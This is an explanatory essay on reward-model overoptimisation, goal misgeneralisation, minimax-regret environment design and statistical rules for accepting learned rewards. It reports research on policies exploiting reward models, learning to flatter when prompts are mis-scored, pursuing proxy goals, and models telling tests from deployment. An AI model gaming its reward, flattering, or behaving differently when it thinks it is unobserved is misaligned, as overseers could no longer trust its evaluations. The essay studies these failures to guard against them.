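Developers often train a policy on a fixed set of comparisons and then continue training it against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a cautious first stage made the second less safe, contrary to what one might expect. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β, the strength of the KL penalty. They then trained each version further against the mean score of three reward models and measured true performance by accuracy on GSM8K.

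At each step, they divided the learned reward and the true reward each by its starting size, then subtracted the true figure from the learned one. Their damage score is the sum of the positive differences over the whole run. It was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1.0 and 145.8 at β = 2.38, so the most conservative first stage had the highest score.

The evidence for a general effect is weak. With only three settings, a random ordering would match this pattern one time in six. The difference between learned and true reward was also negative for most of the training, which by the paper's definition means that the learned reward was doing worse than the true one, relative to their starting values. The damage score leaves out those periods. At β = 0.31 the difference fell as low as −3 million, which suggests that the method divided by a starting reward close to zero.

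Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β reduces the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, and that the less varied policy then exploits the reward models faster. But the measured entropy was about 0.81 to 0.82 in all three cases. The proof in their appendix also shows entropy rising with β, which contradicts the proposition it is meant to support. The second stage's KL penalty also depended on β, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a conservative first stage from that of a different second stage.

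Their result also concerns a different form of caution from the ensemble rules, because a high β keeps the policy close to its reference whether or not the reward is uncertain. The experiment didn't test training against the ensemble minimum or with a variance penalty. It does give some reason to doubt the assumption that a policy that stays close to its reference in one stage will be safe in the next, but a convincing test would need more values of β, repeated runs and the same second stage for every policy.

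Their reward models also stayed fixed throughout the second stage. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* instead retrained the reward model between rounds, using new preferences from a gold model. The reward models became more robust, particularly when training combined the comparisons from every round. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four. New comparisons can correct an error that every member of an ensemble shares, provided the judges notice it. Human judges can overrate an answer, but the gold model in these experiments could not, because it was also the standard of truth.

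## Worst-case regret over situations and goal misgeneralisation

Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee a policy that pursues what the reward measures. Training scores a policy only on its behaviour in the training situations, so a policy that pursues a different objective gets the same score if it behaves the same way there. It may then follow that objective when the situation changes.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes with varying walls, but always put the cheese in the upper right corner. When they later placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and ran to the upper right corner, as if it had learned to go to the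 corner instead of the cheese. A skilled policy with the wrong goal can do much more harm than an incompetent one, such as a mouse that blunders into walls.

Varied training doesn't prevent this unless it varies what distinguishes the intended goal from the one the agent might learn instead. In CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right, an agent trained with many different obstacles still ran to the right and often missed coins placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

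### Levels that tell the goals apart

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turns these examples into a model. A level is one configuration of the environment, such as a maze with its walls, starting point and cheese. The policy can see which level it is in. The true goal is the one the developer rewards, and the proxy goal is the one the policy might follow instead.

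A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best true value. Mazes with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing, and most others are distinguishing. A share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

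Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so let ε be how far below it a trained policy may fall. The first theorem concerns standard training, which maximises the average value over training levels. It assumes that values lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average value in training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, where it loses more than βC of the true value. The proof uses a policy that always follows the proxy goal. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

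By the second theorem, any policy whose largest expected regret over all levels is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best true value in deployment. This holds whatever α and β are, and the developer doesn't need to know what the proxy goal is. Because the policy can see the level, some policy is best in every level, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so in any mixture of levels.

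Suppose finding the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, ε is 0.02, and the cheese is never in the corner after deployment. If it is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99 in training, which is close enough to the best possible 1. In deployment it gets 0. With α at 5%, that mouse averages 0.95 and no longer qualifies, but one that runs to the corner in 40% of the distinguishing mazes still does. If the distinguishing mazes are of the same kind before and after deployment, the largest losses that the two objectives allow are:

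| Distinguishing levels in training | Near-best average value | Near-minimax regret |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Using the same ε for both objectives biases the comparison in favour of minimax regret. An average within 0.02 of the best allows complete failure in 2% of mazes, while a largest regret of 0.02 means finding the cheese at least 98% of the time in every solvable maze. The second theorem therefore leaves most of the difficulty, which is meeting this stricter bound, to the training method. The first theorem shows only that a bad policy can meet the average-case criterion, not that training will produce one.

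Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that a policy within ε of the best value under every possible mix of levels must be within ε of minimax regret. Another training method might find such a policy, but any policy that is safe against every shift in the mix must meet this regret bound.

### What the policy has to be able to see

The minimum regret of zero depends on the policy seeing the level. In the developer's table, the smallest worst-case regret was about 3.64. If the developer could see which column applied, they could avoid any regret by choosing full use in one and the current system in the other.

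When the policy can't observe everything that matters, the bound in the second theorem grows to ε plus the difference between the smallest worst-case regret and the smallest regret achievable under the deployment mix. In the developer's table, if a flaw has a probability of 5%, full use has an expected regret of 1 and the difference is 2.64. The minimax mixture of full and limited use is worth exactly that much less than full use at this probability, 5.86 instead of 8.5.

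*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem during training. Once regret has fallen to the minimax bound on every level, an adversary that looks for the largest regret keeps proposing levels where regret can't be reduced further. Learning then stops, even if the policy could still improve on other levels. The paper's refinement keeps the minimax guarantee and continues to improve the policy on those other levels.

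### Why maximin value fails

A cautious developer might instead train for the highest possible value in the worst level. Some mazes are impossible, though, because walls surround the cheese:

| | Cheese in corner | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese walled in | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

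Maximin value ranks all three policies equally. Minimising worst-case regret selects the right one, because every policy has zero regret in the impossible maze, where none could do better. Removing impossible mazes wouldn't fully fix maximin value. If the best possible value in the hardest remaining maze is 0.3, maximin value gives no reason to exceed 0.3 in any other maze.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried this with an adversary that searched for mazes where the mouse scored low. For most training mixes, about 80% of the mazes the adversary collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting policies did badly even in mazes with the cheese in the corner.

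### An adversary that proposes levels

Domain randomisation, the standard way to train in varied environments, draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximises the average value. Regret-based environment design, which Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds an adversary that changes the distribution as the policy learns, to find levels with high regret. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives the theoretical reason to expect this to work. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the policy minimises worst-case regret.

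Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two versions. The simpler one, robust prioritised level replay, repeats two operations:

1. Draw new levels from the ordinary training distribution, estimate the policy's regret in each, and store those with the highest regret in a buffer.
2. Train the policy on levels from the buffer and update their regret estimates.

The second version, ACCEL, also edits the stored levels, for example by moving a wall or the mouse's starting point. It keeps the edited copies that have high regret, so it can turn one useful level into many.

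Regret depends on the best possible value in a level. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that regret cannot be computed exactly in complex environments because that requires the optimal policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two estimates. One subtracts the current average return from the highest return achieved on the level so far in training. The other subtracts it from the true maximum return, which a program can calculate in a small maze but not in most realistic tasks.

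### Three grid worlds

Their experiments used mazes of 13 by 13 squares:

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese elsewhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests |

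The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and then tested the policies on distinguishing levels. They also checked that the policies with low scores on this test were competent. These policies did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or hoarded keys.

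Agents trained with domain randomisation misgeneralised until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. The regret-based methods usually needed a far smaller share, and all of them succeeded at 1% in the corner world. ACCEL with the exact maximum did well in all three worlds at every positive share tested. The training settings imply that a run in either cheese world sampled roughly 1.6 million new mazes, so only about 16 of them would have distinguished the goals at the lowest share.

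Longer training reduced misgeneralisation less effectively than regret-based methods did. In the dish world, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising at a share of 0.1% when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps helped less than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods. Regret-based runs took only about twice as long for the same number of steps, so extra computing time doesn't explain the difference.

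Every regret-based method except ACCEL with the exact maximum still misgeneralised when the share of distinguishing levels was low enough. With no distinguishing levels, the adversary had nothing to copy, because the edits in the main experiments couldn't create such levels. When edits could move the cheese freely, ACCEL succeeded even when it started with no distinguishing levels. Some otherwise robust policies missed the cheese in a few positions.

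The worst failure was in the key world, where ACCEL with the estimated maximum did worse than domain randomisation. A policy that hoards keys rarely happens to open three chests quickly. Suppose it averages 1.5 in such a level and has never scored above 1.6, although 2.8 is possible. Its estimated regret is 0.1 but its true regret is 1.3, so the adversary discards a level that would correct the policy.

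Researchers are working on better regret estimates. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) also found that existing estimates miss challenging levels, and proposed one that finds them more reliably. Other researchers choose levels that the policy solves only some of the time. This avoids estimating a maximum, but a mouse that always runs to the corner almost never solves a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so the method could miss the levels that matter most here.

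### Which goal a policy picks up

The percentages from these experiments don't apply to other systems, because they depend on how easily the policy learns each goal. In the dish world, the researchers deliberately encoded the dish's position six times in the mouse's input and the cheese's only once. When they encoded each position once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares.

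It is also hard to predict which goal an agent will pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in its mazes. The study gave each object a score for each of 108 agents, and these scores predicted which object of an unseen pair an agent would favour about 90% of the time. The preferences were therefore coherent, even though training had never compared the objects. Goals from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal. A developer who waits until the end of training to add levels that distinguish between goals may therefore have to undo a goal that the policy already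 has.

### Can the adversary reach the levels that matter?

The second theorem covers only levels that the adversary can propose. If the adversary finds levels whose regret is within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. An adversary that never moves the cheese has an η near 1, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

A simulator can move the cheese in a maze, but it is harder to generate every situation a language model will meet. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) give an example where this matters in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught a small language model to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on only the questions labelled A then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but cut accuracy on those labelled B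 from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The rewards on A selected all of Alice's behaviour, including her refusal to answer questions labelled B.

They built this failure on purpose, so it doesn't show how often such failures arise naturally. An adversary could have fixed it easily by proposing questions with label B. A harder case would be a model that behaves differently when it recognises real use. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial tests from deployment. If every proposed prompt looks artificial to the model, none is a distinguishing level, however varied the prompts are. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues more generally that when the training environment is ambiguous between two goals, training may produce an agent that follows the wrong one elsewhere.

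### When the reward in the rare levels is learned

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong there. Suppose a developer learns the mouse's reward from comparisons in mazes where the cheese is always in the corner. A reward for reaching the corner fits these comparisons as well as a reward for reaching the cheese. If the developer learns the corner reward, a mouse that runs to the corner has no regret under it in any maze. The adversary then can't find a maze where the mouse has regret, so minimax regret training doesn't correct the wrong goal.

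Low learned regret still limits true regret if the learned reward is nearly right everywhere. Suppose that in every level, the learned value of every policy is within e of its true value. A policy with a learned regret of at most ε then has a true regret of at most ε + 2e, because the learned reward can undervalue the best policy by up to e and overvalue the chosen one by up to e. A low average error doesn't guarantee such a limit. Fluri et al. (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that for any fixed average error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret after optimisation.

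The adversary can make the errors worse by searching for them. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) applies regret-based design to language models. Its method samples several answers to each prompt and estimates regret as the gap between the highest reward-model score and the average or lowest score. It then writes variants of the prompts with large gaps and trains on them. This raised one model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, from 51.6% to 60.1%, so the search does find useful prompts. But the method assumes the reward model's scores are correct. Suppose every answer to a prompt is worth 5, and the reward model scores a flattering one 12 and the rest correctly. The estimated regret, measured from the lowest score, is 7, but the true regret is zero. The method would favour that prompt and train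 the policy to flatter.

A developer can use the same search to decide where to ask people for demonstrations. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* keeps a posterior over rewards and looks for the environment where the lowest expected regret any policy can achieve is highest. This averages over rewards but takes the worst case over environments. A person then demonstrates the task in that environment, and the method updates the posterior. Suppose the cheese reward and the corner reward are equally probable, and the mouse has time to reach only one place. This regret is zero if the cheese is in the corner or walled in, and 0.5 if it is somewhere else within reach. The person therefore demonstrates the task in a maze where the two rewards require different behaviour. Once this regret is zero in every environment considered, optimising the posterior mean reward gives an optimal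 policy in all of them, provided the posterior hasn't excluded the true reward.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, take a similar approach to handwritten rewards. Like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, they treat a written reward as evidence only about the environments in which the designer tested it. Their method proposes the environment that should reveal most about the true reward, and the designer revises the reward to work there. In a simplified driving task, this improved behaviour in unseen environments faster than the alternatives they tested. They warn that the method works best when the candidate environments include everything the car will meet.

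These methods need someone who can recognise good behaviour in the rare levels. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that still learned to go for the coin when it continued training in new levels without reward information, but that is one game with two obvious candidate goals. If people can't judge behaviour in the rare levels and nothing else reveals the true reward there, that reward is a hidden feature of the level. The smallest worst-case regret is then above zero again whenever the rewards that are still possible require different behaviour, and proposing more levels can't reduce it.

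## Deciding whether a learned reward passes

To turn any of these criteria into an acceptance rule, a developer must choose what to measure, what to compare it with, and what result is good enough to pass. The usual measurement is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers that people or programs have already judged. Training and testing a policy on every candidate reward takes a lot of compute, so a benchmark is useful if it predicts how well the trained policy will perform.

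### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested such predictions against the votes of real users. They chose nine popular reward models, with between 7 and 340 billion parameters, and used each to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts with this language model. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with an answer of random rank, and trained the language model on these pairs using DPO. They then put the nine resulting models and three unmodified models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models.

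After 12,190 votes, the original 8-billion-parameter model had a score of 1,178. The best of the nine scored 1,216, which on the site's scale means winning about 55% of votes against the original. Four of the nine were clearly better than the original. Four others scored slightly lower, though within the margin of error, and the largest reward model produced the lowest score. So nearly half of these well-regarded reward models would have failed a basic acceptance rule that training on the reward should beat not training on it.

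Frick and colleagues then looked for measurements that would have predicted these results. The best predictor was how often a reward model picked the answer that people preferred from a pair. How well it ranked whole language models had almost no predictive value. Scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the results, but the nine reward models had been chosen partly for their high RewardBench scores, so those scores varied little.

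They also tried several ways to combine scores across prompt categories, such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts. They rescaled the scores in each category to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then rated each reward model by its best category, its worst, or something in between. Ratings close to the worst category's score predicted the votes best, with a correlation of 0.80 for accuracy, and nearly every other metric showed the same trend. They suggest that the language model can exploit a weakness in any category during training. If so, a developer should apply something close to a worst-case rule across categories, even when averaging within each one.

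Nine reward models are too few to establish this. A correlation of 0.80 across nine points is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.96. Frick and colleagues also tried dozens of combinations of metric and category. With fifty independent metrics that had no predictive value, the best would still reach 0.80 on nine reward models about one time in five, which is the optimiser's curse again. The trend across many metrics is some reassurance, but they were all tested on the same nine reward models. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one base model, and that a reward model may need different properties for DPO on a fixed set of answers than for PPO.

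### What other benchmarks have found

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used artificial preferences to get more comparisons. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 pairs. Accuracy predicted regret fairly well for best-of-n (rank correlation 0.75) and less well for PPO (0.61). Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to very different regret.

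Accuracy would be enough to judge a learned reward if its score were the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. At 75% accuracy, half of a high-scoring answer's lead would then be real on average, and at 90%, about nine tenths would be. Some of the reward models clearly departed from this pattern. True quality hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stronger under one choice of true reward, but under another it fell for almost every learned reward, even at similar accuracy.

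In their experiment with best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted regret on mathematics prompts, with a correlation of 0.61. For PPO, the correlation was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects behaviour on others. If so, a weakness in one category could do damage in others, as Frick and colleagues' explanation of why weak categories matter most requires. The experiment didn't test their scoring rule, however.

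The largest test is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them written by people and not previously published. In five of its six categories, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the average score correlated at 0.87 with performance when the reward model chose the best of 16 answers.

The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that the benchmark identified the poor ones but didn't distinguish among the rest. Reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, as long as the reward model and the policy shared a base model and training prompts. When either differed, performance dropped sharply, and some of the highest-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement. Other benchmarks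 had the same limitation. Wen and colleagues couldn't have seen the effect of mismatched base models, because all their reward models started from the same model as the policy.

Razin and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the difference between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning it can do worse than a less accurate one.

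The overall RewardBench 2 score is a plain average of the six categories, so it is not evidence for or against the finding about weak categories. The category scores do show why the rescaling matters. All 21 of the leading reward models that Malik and colleagues list scored lowest on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Ranking them by their lowest raw score would therefore rank them on that category alone, and move Gemini 2.5 Pro from fifth place to second. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also checks its rankings against best-of-n and PPO, using a policy with only half a billion parameters.

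A developer who plans to use best-of-n can therefore choose a reward model largely by benchmark accuracy. A developer who plans to use PPO can rule out poor reward models with a benchmark, but has to train a policy to find out whether a decent one works. Malik and colleagues advise applying the method behind a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model, instead of using the finished reward model.

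### A limit on what the policy could lose

A benchmark ranks reward models but doesn't limit how much a policy trained on one could lose. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate such a limit for rewards inferred from demonstrations:

1. Draw many possible rewards from the posterior.
2. For each one, compute the policy's regret.
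3. Sort the regrets from smallest to largest and report one slightly above the chosen percentile.

With 1,000 independent draws and the 95th percentile, the method reports the 961st-smallest regret instead of the 950th, which gives 95% confidence that the true percentile is no higher. This confidence accounts only for random variation in the first step's draws. At that confidence level, the policy's regret has at most a 5% probability of exceeding the reported figure if the posterior is right.

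In 200 small grid worlds, the reported bound was at least as high as the true regret 98% of the time. On average it was 0.94 too high after one demonstration and 0.13 too high after nine. An older bound was 143 and 48 too high for the same numbers of demonstrations, although no policy in these worlds could lose more than 10. However, the true rewards were drawn at random much as the prior assumed, so the tests couldn't show what happens with a bad prior. The reported bound was often too low when the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time but the method assumed near-perfect demonstrations.

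A driving simulation compared this method with a worst-case bound over all possible rewards. The demonstrator avoided other cars and changed lanes at random. The table shows the bounds on regret for three policies, averaged over 20 runs:

| Policy | Collisions | 95th-percentile bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road but ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
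| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last. It assumes that the reward depends entirely on whichever feature differs most between the policy and the demonstration. For the safe driver, that feature was time spent in the right lane. The posterior gives little weight to rewards that depend only on this feature, because they don't explain why the demonstrator avoided other cars.

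The 95th-percentile bound ranks the policies correctly, but the gap between 0.85 and 1.09 is narrow, and the method doesn't provide a threshold for acceptance. If the bound is too high, the developer can collect more evidence. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same bound to decide which demonstrations to request.

### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the shortest test that separates aligned systems from misaligned ones and that any candidate can take, like a driving test. They call a policy ε-aligned if its value from every state is within ε of the best possible under the tester's reward. This criterion is worst-case over states, with the reward held fixed. The test designer limits how often a misaligned policy may pass and how often an aligned one may fail, then looks for the smallest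 set of questions that meets both limits.

Under strong assumptions, no misaligned system can pass. The tester must know their own reward, the system must act optimally for some reward, and both rewards must be weighted sums of the same features. Take a state in which the tester considers action a best and action b worse. Let Φ(a) and Φ(b) be the expected discounted totals of each feature if the system takes that action and then follows the tester's best policy. The system's weights w must satisfy

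w · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0.

If this holds for every such pair of actions, everything the system might do is also optimal for the tester. Many of the conditions are redundant, so in a small island world two questions are enough: whether the system prefers reaching the goal to walking around, and whether it prefers walking on land to entering the water.

Passing this test certifies the system's behaviour throughout that environment, including in states the questions don't cover. This is possible because the system is assumed to act optimally, so the tester can infer its behaviour from weights. If the tester can only observe individual actions, no test can certify exact alignment, since the system might act differently next time.

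We can run such a test directly on a learned reward, because it can score any two outcomes. But people can't write down their own weights, so the method has to infer them from comparisons. With a simulated person in a driving task, the best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, one of them with only six questions. A pilot study with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

### How many comparisons are enough

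A developer who runs the trial described earlier, in which new people compare the frozen policy's answers with the current system's, needs a threshold for the result. Medicine usually uses a significance test, under which the standard treatment stays unless the results would be improbable if the new treatment were no better.

Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, argues that this is a poor way to make decisions. The conventional test allows a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a treatment, and a 10% to 20% chance of wrongly rejecting one that is better by a clinically important amount. The theory gives no reason for these figures, and they don't depend on how much patients lose from each mistake.

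Manski's example is an early trial of a drug combination for severe COVID-19. Within 28 days, 19 of 99 patients who received the drugs died, compared with 25 of 100 who did not. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the drugs had shown no benefit. Manski thinks a doctor could reasonably have seen the result as weak evidence in their favour, especially since no standard treatment was known to work well. The drugs didn't reduce deaths in later, larger trials, but doctors in early 2020 had to choose without that information.

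Expected regret takes the size of a mistake into account. For a trial with 145 patients per treatment, where success is worth 1 and failure 0, *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) reports a largest expected regret of 0.01 for choosing the treatment with the better average and 0.05 for using a 5% significance test. The test does worst when the new treatment raises the success rate by about 8 percentage points, an improvement it misses about 60% of the time.

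Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, use this idea to choose a sample size. The planner decides on the largest acceptable regret, ε, and collects enough data to guarantee it. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, a trial of two treatments is always large enough with

n ≥ 1/(2e · ε²)

people per treatment, where e is about 2.718. For ε = 0.05, this is 74. They also cover choices among several treatments, which standard significance tests don't handle well. With five treatments and the same ε, 644 people per treatment are enough. These formulas are cautious. For two treatments and ε = 0.01, the formula requires 1,840 people per treatment, although the calculation above found that about 145 would do.

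The difference can be large in practice. A melanoma trial enrolled 1,939 patients to compare lymph node surgery with observation. Its planners had accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-percentage-point difference in survival, which implies an acceptable regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. Manski reports that 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret within that limit, using a measure of welfare that also counted a side effect of surgery.

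A developer can score each comparison +1 if the person prefers the new policy and −1 if they prefer the current system. If the developer chooses whichever wins more comparisons, the maximum expected regret is about 0.17/√n for n comparisons, so about 290 comparisons reduce it to 0.01. With a 5% significance test, the developer needs about 7,000 comparisons to reach the same maximum.

This calculation treats wrongly accepting a policy and wrongly rejecting one as equally bad when the amount lost is the same. Aleksey Tetenov proposed a rule in 2012, which Opocher describes, that counts regret from wrong acceptance K times as heavily. The developer accepts the new policy if its estimated advantage exceeds a certain number of standard errors:

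| K | Required advantage, in standard errors | Equivalent significance level |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.26 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 20% |
| 102 | 1.64 | 5% |

The conventional 5% test therefore suits someone who considers wrong acceptance about 100 times as bad as wrong rejection. A developer may have reasons for such a strong preference, but choosing K openly lets others question it.

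### Three hundred clean tests

Rare, serious failures need a separate calculation, because a few hundred comparisons may not include any. If a policy fails on a share f of inputs, it passes all 300 independent tests with probability (1 − f)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when f is 0.99%, so 300 tests without a failure put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. A policy at that limit would still fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. For n tests without a failure, the limit is about 3/n.

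Whether 1% is low enough depends on how much a failure loses. Suppose that, compared with the current system, each success gains 1 unit and each failure loses 50. The new policy is then better on average if f is below 1/51, or about 2%. A developer who wants 95% confidence that it is needs 152 clean tests, while one who averages over f, starting from a uniform prior, needs only 50. Under maximin value, no number of clean tests is enough, for the same reason as before. If a failure loses 1,000 units, the two developers need about 3,000 and 1,000 clean tests respectively.

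These limits apply only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. If 5% of real prompts are of a kind the tests leave out, the policy might fail on all of them, so the limit after 300 tests without a failure rises from 1% to about 6%. More tests of the same kind can't bring it below 5%. If the tests include every kind of prompt, but some kinds are up to ten times as common in real use as in the tests, the limit after 300 tests without a failure is about 10%.

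The developer also has to test the policy that people will use. In the earlier example with two answers, the reference policy gave the harmful answer one time in 10,000, and training at β = 1 raised that rate to 69%. A set of 300 tests of the reference policy would miss the harmful answer 97% of the time, while a handful of tests of the trained policy would almost certainly find it.

### Stakes, reversibility and a fallback

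Using 95% confidence for every decision is also a convention. The economist and philosopher Brian Hill has proposed that decisions with higher stakes should require more confidence in the beliefs that guide them. In Hill's model, the decision maker has a series of nested sets of priors, from a narrow set held with little confidence to a wide one held with great confidence. The stakes determine which set to use, and the decision maker then applies a rule such as maxmin expected utility to that set.

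The developer who found flaws in 3 of the last 60 reward models (5%) can put an upper limit on p of about 12% with 95% confidence, or about 20% with 99.9% confidence. Full use is best only when p is below 18%, so requiring 99.9% confidence instead of 95% would change the developer's choice from full use to limited use.

Multiplying every entry in the table by 1,000 wouldn't change the choice under the Bayes criterion, but it could change the choice under Hill's rule. A Bayesian would object that demanding more confidence counts the losses twice, because the entries already reflect how bad they are. But the entries don't reflect how well the evidence supports the 5%. An estimate based on 60 reward models may be good enough for a small experiment but too weak for a decision that affects millions of people.

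Reversibility can matter more than any of these choices. Suppose the table's losses build up evenly over a year, and the developer can detect a flaw within a month and restore the current system. Full use of a flawed reward then loses about 1.7 units instead of 20, and limited use loses about 0.2 instead of 2. Under the Bayes criterion, full use is now best whenever p is below 73%, up from 18%. Full use is now also best under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 1.7, compared with 4 for limited use. Under maximin value, keeping the current system is still best. If the harm happens immediately, or nobody notices it within the year, the original figures still apply.

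A cautious rule also needs a safe fallback. Manski argues that in medicine, putting the burden of proof on a new treatment might be reasonable if the standard one is known to work well. But suppose a developer's current system might contain a security flaw that would reduce its value by 15 units, and either new policy would remove the flaw. Relative to the current system without the flaw, keeping the current system is worth either 0 or −15, while limited use is still worth at least −2. Maximin value then favours limited use over keeping the current system.
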